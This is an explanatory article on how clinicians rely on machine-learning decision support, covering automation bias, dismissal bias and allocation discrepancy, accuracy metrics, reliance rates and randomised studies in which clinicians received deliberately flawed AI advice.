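# Automation bias, dismissal bias and allocation discrepancy when clinicians use machine-learning decision support

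## How a model's output becomes a decision about a patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems apply rules written by hand, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program builds a model from a large number of past cases with known outcomes, and the model then estimates the outcome for a new patient. The model affects patients only through how people respond to it. If staff ignore an accurate model's alerts, care doesn't change, and an inaccurate model does harm only to the extent that people act on its output or are reassured when it gives no alert.

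Clinicians may follow a model when the available evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or discount it when they should act on it (dismissal bias). Even when everyone uses the model as intended, its output can divert care from one group of patients (allocation discrepancy).

In the United States, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether the clinician can check its advice. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, software is exempt only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily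 on the recommendation itself. Software that reads scans is therefore still regulated as a device. So is software for urgent decisions, because the agency thinks a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for the review.

### Three kinds of output

A risk score estimates how likely an event is, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alert.

When a model reads a medical image, it usually outputs a suspected finding and marks its location. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied such software at twelve German breast-screening sites. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If she calls it normal but the model rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and she has to accept or reject the suggestion.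 Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted the suggestion in 1,077 (48%). Those acceptances led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses.

The software also tags the least suspicious examinations as normal. Readers still sent 8,032 examinations with that tag to a consensus conference, and 20 cancers were found among them. Some of those readers probably did not see the tag, because only one of the two radiologists was using the software in more than half of the AI-supported examinations.

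A language model returns its advice as ordinary text. AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's primary-care clinics in Kenya, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the consultation, and the model automatically comments on diagnosis and treatment. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a child's heart condition. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication.

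*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the tool in which clinicians could accept, modify or ignore its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, meaning that something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. The clinician had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Because clinicians can follow free-text advice in part, adherence is harder to count than when a radiologist clicks accept or reject.

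Better decisions do not guarantee better results for patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that, across 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, clinicians with access to AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This took an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. In the later randomised trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, with no significant difference after adjustment. Failures were rare enough that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

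### One patient, from data to record

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a risk score in enough detail to trace how its output becomes a decision about a patient. The system, CHARTwatch, runs on the 78-bed general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and predicts which patients will deteriorate. We can follow a hypothetical 70-year-old woman who comes onto that ward with pneumonia.

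Every hour a script pulls a patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases. If nobody has taken her blood pressure lately, the script carries the last reading forward and records how old it is. The model turns these data into a score, and thresholds sort the score into low, medium or high risk.

Suppose a patient's risk score crosses into the high group. CHARTwatch pages her medical team's phone and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. It then sends no further pages about her for 48 hours, because repeats would wear the staff out. The hospital's agreed response includes vital signs every four hours, which a doctor must order and a nurse must measure. When assigning the next shift, the charge nurse also tries to give high-risk patients to the more experienced nurses.

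Staff did not always respond in this way. Pou-Prom and colleagues counted an alert as followed if the patient had at least four sets of vital signs in the next 24 hours, which is less strict than the pathway itself. By that measure, staff followed 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later. The remaining quarter may not all have been errors, because the measure does not distinguish cases where a doctor examined the patient and found her improving from cases where a tired team overlooked a good alert.

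The patient's record then includes whatever the staff do. The extra vital signs affect her next score, because the model uses both the readings and the time since they were last taken. If early treatment works and she goes home well, the record shows an alert but no deterioration, just as it would after a false alarm.

### Counting a model's errors

Three measures describe how often such a model is right, and each depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate, and the model flags 150.

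| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Model does not flag | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Ward staff mainly experience the PPV, because they see the alerts and find out whether each one was real, but they do not see the 40 missed patients as a group.

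A lower threshold catches more patients but also causes more false alarms. If the model now flags 80 of the 100 who will deteriorate and 240 of the others, sensitivity rises to 80% and PPV falls to 25%, so three in four alerts are false.

At St. Michael's, clinicians said they would accept two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a threshold that they expected to give a positive predictive value (PPV) of 40%, or 1.5 false alerts for each true one. In use, the PPV was 27%, or about 2.7 false alerts for each true one. The model classed about 56% of the patients who went on to deteriorate as high risk. Most of the rest had reached medium risk at some point in their stay, but a medium-risk score does not trigger a page.

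### A vocabulary for what goes wrong

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2018, gave names to the problems at this stage. In it, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues asked how machine learning might widen differences in care between "protected groups" (populations that have suffered human and structural bias in the past) and other patients.

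A model can acquire label bias before any clinician sees it. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Label bias arises when the label is an imperfect stand-in that reflects unequal care, and so does not mean the same thing for all patients. If doctors have systematically misdiagnosed depression in one group, a model that learns from their diagnoses will repeat the pattern. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that used the cost of past care as a measure of need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Developers usually compute sensitivity and PPV against the same faulty labels, so a model that reproduces past neglect can score very well, and label bias is hard to spot from the measures in the table above.

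Rajkomar and colleagues list four "biases in interactions with clinicians". One is automation bias, which usually means any over-reliance on an automated system. They use the term more narrowly, for cases where clinicians do not know that a model is less accurate for a specific group, trust it too much, and act inappropriately on its wrong predictions.

A feedback loop begins when a clinician accepts a model's incorrect recommendation. The recommended treatment then always matches the one the patient received, and the model learns to repeat the mistake when it is next trained. Suppose a model recommends the wrong drug for 50 patients in 1,000 and the doctors prescribe whatever it recommends. The recommendation and the prescription will match in all 1,000 records, so nothing in them will distinguish the 50 errors.

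Dismissal bias is a conscious or unconscious desensitisation to alerts that are systematically incorrect for a protected group. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of an early-warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treat alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many false or irrelevant alerts respond to them less, as one form of dismissal bias. Ueda and colleagues later use "rejection bias" to mean desensitisation to excessive alerts in general, not only to those that are incorrect for a particular group.

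Allocation discrepancy occurs when a protected group receives disproportionately few positive predictions, so the resources that follow those predictions, such as extra clinical attention or social services, do not reach the group. Staff who follow the model faithfully will produce this discrepancy even if no clinician misjudges a case. Ueda and colleagues instead define it by a low positive predictive value (PPV), which is different because a group can have a low PPV while receiving many positive predictions, most of them false.

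### Two cases

To show how these problems arise, Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a hospital that builds a model to warn a rapid response team about patients who will need intensive care within six hours. The training data include too few African American patients, and the model is less accurate for them. It may have lower sensitivity in this group and miss more patients who are getting worse. If the team has come to rely on alerts to find these patients, nobody checks the ones the model missed. The model may also have a lower positive predictive value in this group. Staff then learn that its alerts for African American patients are often false and start to discount them, including the true ones.

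One model can cause both harms on the same ward. Suppose the table above describes the majority group, and that 100 of 1,000 African American patients on the ward will deteriorate. Suppose the model flags 40 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900, giving a sensitivity of 40% and a PPV of 25%. It misses 60 deteriorating patients, compared with 40 in the majority group. If staff also respond to only half of the alerts for African American patients, another 20 deteriorating patients get no response, for a total of 80 out of 100. Telling staff to trust the model less would not help those 20, because the model flagged them correctly and staff trusted it too little to respond.

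In the other case, a hospital wants to shorten stays. It has a limited number of case managers, who arrange what patients need in order to leave. It builds a model to find the patients who could go home earliest, so that case managers can prevent delays for them. Patients from poor or predominantly African American ZIP codes (US postal districts) tend to stay longer, so the model directs case managers towards patients from richer, mostly white neighbourhoods. This can happen even if its predictions are perfectly accurate, so greater accuracy would not help. Leaving race out of the data would not help much, since complex models can infer a patient's group from other information. The case is based on events at University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee identified the problem and wrote a checklist for building and deploying later models.

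### Three standards of fairness

Rajkomar and colleagues propose three standards for judging a decision-support system. Equal outcomes means protected groups benefit from the model as much as other patients or, in a stronger form, that any existing gap in health outcomes also narrows. Equal performance means the model is equally accurate across groups, measured by sensitivity, by sensitivity and specificity together, or by positive predictive value. Equal allocation means the model assigns resources to the groups at equal rates, possibly after adjustment for relevant differences such as other illnesses.

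These standards conflict when a condition is more common in one group than another and the model makes some mistakes. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. In a group where 10% of patients deteriorate, it produces 60 true and 90 false alerts per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 40%. In a group where 5% deteriorate, it produces 30 true and 95 false alerts, a PPV of 24%. Staff will find the second group's alerts less reliable even though the model is equally sensitive and specific for both, and the groups will receive different numbers of alerts. No adjustment can make all of these measures equal across the groups at once. A hospital that lowers the alert threshold for one group to catch more of its sick patients also sends more false alarms about that group, which gives staff a reason to ignore its alerts.

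The preferred standard depends on the use. Rajkomar and colleagues favour equal sensitivity for the intensive-care model, where the danger is missing a patient, and equal PPV where staff have begun to ignore one group's alerts. They favour equal allocation when the labels are suspect. For example, if doctors used to refer too few African American women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine the heart's arteries, a model that accurately predicts those decisions will recommend it for too few of them. They rank equal outcomes highest, but find it the hardest standard to assess before a system is in use.

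Rajkomar and colleagues use cases to argue for a framework, and they did not measure how clinicians behave. They cite an earlier systematic review for automation bias and a study of bedside monitor alarms in intensive care for dismissal bias. They also acknowledge that clinicians might instead make up for a model's weakness in one group by watching those patients more closely.

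## What automation bias is and how reliance is measured

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied people flying with computers that monitored the instruments. Airlines had automated their cockpits to reduce human error, and the computers were usually right. Mosier and Skitka thought automation might also produce new errors, because people would treat a computer's prompt as a shortcut and stop looking for information themselves.

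Skitka distinguishes two such errors in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

A doctor makes a commission error if she prescribes a drug that the software recommends even though the patient's chart records a bad reaction to it. A nurse makes an omission error if a patient is struggling to breathe and he walks past her because the early-warning system has not paged anyone. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no advice and no response.

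### Skitka's experiment

Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and respond to 100 events by pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action on six others.

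Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so general inattention can't explain the omissions. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid did not make the work feel easier, and the students who had it were no better with the joystick. They seem to have become less watchful without freeing up attention for the main task.

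### Complacency, trust and justified deference

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single attention-based model of both.

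Complacency and automation bias can occur separately. A complacent doctor makes no error on a day when the system makes none, and an attentive doctor can still show automation bias if she reads the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight. Skitka ran further studies in which people saw the automated and the other information equally clearly, to separate those who never look at the other evidence from those who look and discount it. A better screen layout might help the first group but would do little for the second.

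Trust is a belief or feeling about a system, while reliance is behaviour. The students in Skitka's study believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed their over-reliance.

Not every wrong decision that follows wrong advice counts as automation bias. Suppose a model rates a scan as clear, the radiologist also finds nothing, and a tumour shows up a year later. She had no evidence that should have led her to a different decision. Skitka could clearly identify commission errors because the gauges in her experiment were always accurate. Hospitals rarely have such a reliable check, so whether the evidence at the time was strong enough to justify rejecting the advice is often a matter of judgement.

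This matters for Rajkomar and colleagues' narrower use of the term, in which clinicians do not know that a model is less accurate for one group of patients. A doctor who has heard only that a model is right 90% of the time may reasonably defer to it. If it is right only 70% of the time for some of her patients, her deference still harms them. Telling her the second figure might solve the problem, but Skitka's students made the errors even though they already knew that their aid was fallible.

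### When deference is right

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
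| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If a clinician is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI is right in 90, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 30 cases on average, and the AI will be right in 22.5 of those. The clinician will be right in 90 cases if she always defers to the AI. To do better, she has to override it selectively and be right in more than half of her overrides. If she overrides it in 10 of the 30 disagreements and is right in 6, she gains 6 cases and loses 4, for a total of 92. If she picks the 10 at random, she will be right in 2.5 of them on average, for a total of 85. Even with perfect selection she could reach only 97.5, because she and the AI are both wrong in the other 2.5 cases.

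In practice, errors are rarely independent, since some cases are hard for everyone. In the extreme case, where the clinician is never right when the AI is wrong, they disagree in only 15 cases, the AI is right in all of them, and no override can help. The value of a human check therefore depends on both the clinician's accuracy and whether she makes different mistakes from the AI.

Counting right answers also treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a disease does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test, a clinician should override the AI's "no" whenever the patient has more than a 1 in 11 chance of having the disease.

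Now suppose that for one group of patients the AI is right only 70% of the time, while the clinician is still right 75% of the time. They disagree in 40 cases out of 100, and the clinician is right in 22.5 of these. If she defers to the AI here as she does elsewhere, 70 cases out of 100 get the right answer, five fewer than without the AI.

The hospital could easily overlook this. If the group makes up a tenth of its patients, always deferring to the model raises overall accuracy from 75% to 88%. Trusting the clinician for this group and the model for everyone else would raise it to 88.5%, and few audits would detect that half-point difference.

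### How often current systems beat physicians

The AI's lead in that example is modest by current standards. Microsoft researchers compared a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with physicians in *Science* in October 2026, and the company presented the work in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of experts who work through a case together. It decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Earlier comparisons mostly used multiple-choice questions. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit.

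The test had two parts, one with 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one with more ordinary cases drawn from a database of emergency admissions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

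On the emergency cases MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Microsoft released an earlier version of the study in 2025, in which the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The objection about textbooks was fair, since references raised physicians' accuracy by 14 points in the new version, but that was less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system. The physicians still worked alone, and the study did not include specialist teams.

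In another *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases (summarised in epocrates, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026).

Hospitals usually presume that the clinician is right unless the software gives her a good reason to change her mind. These results support the opposite presumption for diagnoses of this kind, because a physician who overrides such a system when she reads the same facts differently will usually be wrong. If the errors were independent, exactly one of MAI-DxO and the physician would be right in about 59 of 100 difficult cases, and MAI-DxO would be right in 53 of those 59. In the emergency cases, exactly one would be right in about 52 of 100, and MAI-DxO would be right in 42 of those 52.

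A clinician has a better case for disagreeing with the system when she has information that the system lacks. A simulated case file contains everything there is to find, but on a ward, a patient's daughter may have mentioned that he stopped taking his tablets without anyone recording it. Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

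With a lead this large, complete deference to MAI-DxO could also benefit a patient group for which it is less accurate. If physicians alone are right in 47% of a group's emergency cases, MAI-DxO's accuracy for that group would have to fall from 80% to below 47% before complete deference did worse. With a smaller fall, the group would still gain, but less than other patients would.

None of this applies to weaker tools. About three in four of CHARTwatch's pages at St. Michael's were false alarms, so a nurse who has examined a patient and judged her stable has good reason to trust that judgement over the page. Whether to trust the tool or the clinician by default depends on the tool, the task and the patients.

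### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Clinicians rely on advice appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Two rates measure this, and both are calculated from cases in which the clinician answered before seeing the advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when their initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse.

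Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, took these rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues and applied them to 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. The physicians used CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. Nobody told the physicians which of CORA's answers were wrong.

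Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 cases, 467 still right at the end | 48 cases, 31 still right at the end |
| Physician first wrong | 171 cases, 110 right at the end | 44 cases, none right at the end |

RAIR is 110 out of 171 (64.3%) and RSR is 31 out of 48 (64.6%). Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective about when they relied on the AI, because blind deference would have produced a high RAIR and an RSR near zero.

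However, the physicians did not judge when to follow CORA well enough to beat its accuracy. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so always following it would have made them about five percentage points more accurate. In the cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, physicians declined CORA's answer 92 times and were right in only 31. By the rule for yes/no questions, these overrides did more harm than good because only about a third were right.

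The same physicians relied on CORA too much in some cases and too little in others. They gave up 17 correct answers to follow wrong advice and missed 61 more by not adopting correct advice. With perfect reliance, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%.

Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, to write CORA's answers. In their separate tests without physicians, the same search system with GPT-5 answered 93% of questions correctly. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so deferring to it is safer on average, but physicians also get less practice at catching errors.

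### What citations did

Citations helped physicians somewhat in deciding when to believe an answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, compared with 65.8% when they found none.

The physicians responded strongly to this signal:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
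| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always kept their own right answer when they found no support for a wrong one, but abandoned it in about two cases out of three when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could really have supported a wrong answer. They think physicians were reading passages about the right disease or drug that did not contain the evidence needed to settle the question.

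This result casts some doubt on the idea that clinicians can guard against errors by checking the basis of a recommendation, which is one of the FDA's conditions for leaving decision support software unregulated. These physicians saw the basis and had to rate it before answering. When they misjudged it, checking seems to have made them more confident in a wrong answer.

The figures for wrong answers are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which could have led physicians both to see support in the citation and to change their minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may already have been partly persuaded. An experiment that paired the same wrong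 answer with different citations would show how much the citations themselves matter.

The overall gain in accuracy has a similar weakness, because part of it may come from answering a second time. Every physician answered first alone and then with CORA, and no comparison group simply reconsidered the question or looked it up in a textbook.

### Why average accuracy hides over-reliance

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for students without it. Their lead came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the 12 events where it was silent or wrong, they gave about 5.6 correct responses, against about 11.8 for the unaided students. At the same rates of correct response, the lead would have disappeared if the aid had failed on 20 events in 100. The overall score therefore depends on how often the aid fails, and it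 is a poor measure of how students respond when it does.

The same is true of CORA. In 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%), the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. If physicians had abandoned the right answer in all 48, their overall accuracy would have fallen by only about four points and would still have been well above their accuracy alone.

Such cases are much more common in a group of patients for whom the model performs poorly. The table below continues the yes/no example, with a clinician who is right 75% of the time without the AI and a smaller group that makes up a tenth of patients. It assumes that the clinician keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her.

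| How the clinician uses the AI | Most patients (AI 90% right) | Smaller group (AI 70% right) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| RAIR 64.3%, RSR 64.6% (as with CORA) | 86.8% | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| RAIR 95%, RSR 10% | 89.6% | 71.4% | 87.8% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 70% | 88% |

A hospital that looked only at the last column would prefer clinicians who defer to the AI almost every time, even though they leave the smaller group of patients worse off than it would be without the AI. Clinicians who relied on the AI as the CORA physicians did would score about two points lower overall, but both groups would do better than without the AI.

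Few evaluations would reveal this. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the clinician and system disagree, especially those in which the system is wrong. The example suggests that results should also be separated by patient group, although each subset will then contain even fewer cases.

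### What RAIR and RSR miss

Both rates require the clinician's answer before seeing the software's output, and clinicians often have none. The German mammography software shows its alert only after the radiologist has called the examination normal, so researchers could calculate a RAIR for it. CHARTwatch, however, may page a team about a patient nobody was thinking about. If the doctor then accepts the score, there is no earlier opinion to compare with her decision.

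These rates usually leave out omission errors for the same reason. A nurse who doesn't check a patient because no alert has come forms no view to keep or abandon. Skitka detected omissions by comparing people with and without the aid, and a hospital would need a similar comparison. Requiring clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice would produce the missing data, but it might also change how they treat the advice, so the results may not apply to wards where the advice comes first.

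The rates also leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI start with the same wrong answer. The AI's agreement may then reassure the clinician enough to stop looking. In the CORA study, both were wrong in 44 decisions, and no physician reached the right answer in any of them. Some might have found it on a second look without CORA, but we can't tell because the study had no comparison group.

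Neither rate accounts for severity, so a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis of melanoma lowers the RSR as much as one who gives up the correct subtype of rosacea.

A low RSR does not prove automation bias either. A physician who guessed correctly between two options, then switched to wrong advice from a system that is usually right, may have made a reasonable decision. To call it bias, we would need to know how strong her own evidence was. Researchers can control the strength of that evidence by planting wrong advice in cases where the correct answer is clear, which would also give them far more than 48 cases to study.

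## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025; later published in *NEJM AI*) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases) and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the physicians had access to the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

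*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The scoring plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave participants points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

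Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-recommendation group. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

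These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. If, in addition, the errors did not affect the 30% of physicians who did not read the advice, the loss among those who did would be about 40 points.

### From lower scores to automation bias

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed recommendations lowered performance by inducing automation bias. The first part of this conclusion, that access to the flawed recommendations lowered scores, is sound. Physicians were randomly assigned access to either correct advice or advice that was wrong in three vignettes, and those with access to the wrong advice scored lower.

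To conclude from this that the physicians over-relied on automation, we also have to assume that they had good enough grounds to reject the advice. The registry entry includes this claim, but a pilot test would be better evidence. For example, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an intensive-care simulation whose six cases the researchers first tested on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the ratings of the AI's advice as safe or unsafe.

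Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute a further assumption, that the physicians went wrong because the advice came from a machine. They argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may go wrong in the same way.

The force of the objection depends on what automation bias means. The physicians may well have shown it if it means following a system's output against the available evidence, even if a colleague could have misled them too. But if it means deferring to machines more than to people, the trial provides no evidence of it, because nobody received the same errors from a human. The two tendencies also call for different remedies. Warning doctors about AI makes most sense if they trust machines too much, and helps less if they would believe any confident second opinion.

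The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Correct advice presumably raised the scores of the error-free group, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. If physicians without advice would have scored 80%, for example, then 4.9 points of the unadjusted 11.6-point gap would come from the loss of useful advice and only 6.7 from the harm of wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group either. The training did not prevent the effect, but it may have reduced it.

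Other experiments did include a baseline, so they could test whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI advice.

### The same advice under two labels

The most direct test of the objection predates the trial. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI system and the rest that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and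 two inaccurate ones.

Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it no less in their final diagnoses.

This result favours Zwaan and her colleagues but isn't conclusive. Given the standard errors that Gaube and colleagues report, the odds of a correct diagnosis could still be about twice as high under one label as under the other, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

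Physicians' performance varied widely on the two cases with inaccurate advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. None of the measured characteristics predicted who would be misled. Because each physician saw only two such cases, some of the variation must be due to chance.

The same group found weak evidence of the opposite result when all the advice was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians were more accurate overall when they thought the advice came from an AI. The gain was three to four per cent within each specialty, and not significant in either one alone. Physicians may be slightly more willing to follow advice they think comes from an AI, but this experiment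 cannot show whether that holds when the advice is wrong.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of 86 intensive-care doctors, provides weaker evidence of the same effect. AI recommendations shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and information from peers shifted them by 70 ml an hour. Only the AI shift was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two shifts differ.

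Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more than human experts for the same error rate.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomising clinicians to no advice, wrong advice from a colleague, or the same wrong advice from an AI. If the groups scored 75%, 60% and 50% respectively, the wrong information would account for 15 points of the loss and its attribution to an AI for another 10. Participants would also need to believe that both sources had the same track record, since it is reasonable to give more weight to a source that is usually right.

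*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment close to this design, in which 370 students judged job applicants' résumés. Students without advice scored 68.2%. Averaged over correct and incorrect advice, those with human advice scored 70.4% and those with AI advice 67.4%. Whether the advice was correct made much more difference than its source, with scores of 72.7% for correct advice and 57.6% for incorrect advice. Incorrect advice lowered scores by 10.6 points, more than twice the 4.5 points that correct advice added. At those rates, advice must be correct about 70% of the time for the average score to match that of students without advice. None of the studies described here reports an equivalent result for physicians.

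### Mammography before language models

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious spots on an image. According to *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity to the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points with the software, while the six best readers' sensitivity to the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points.

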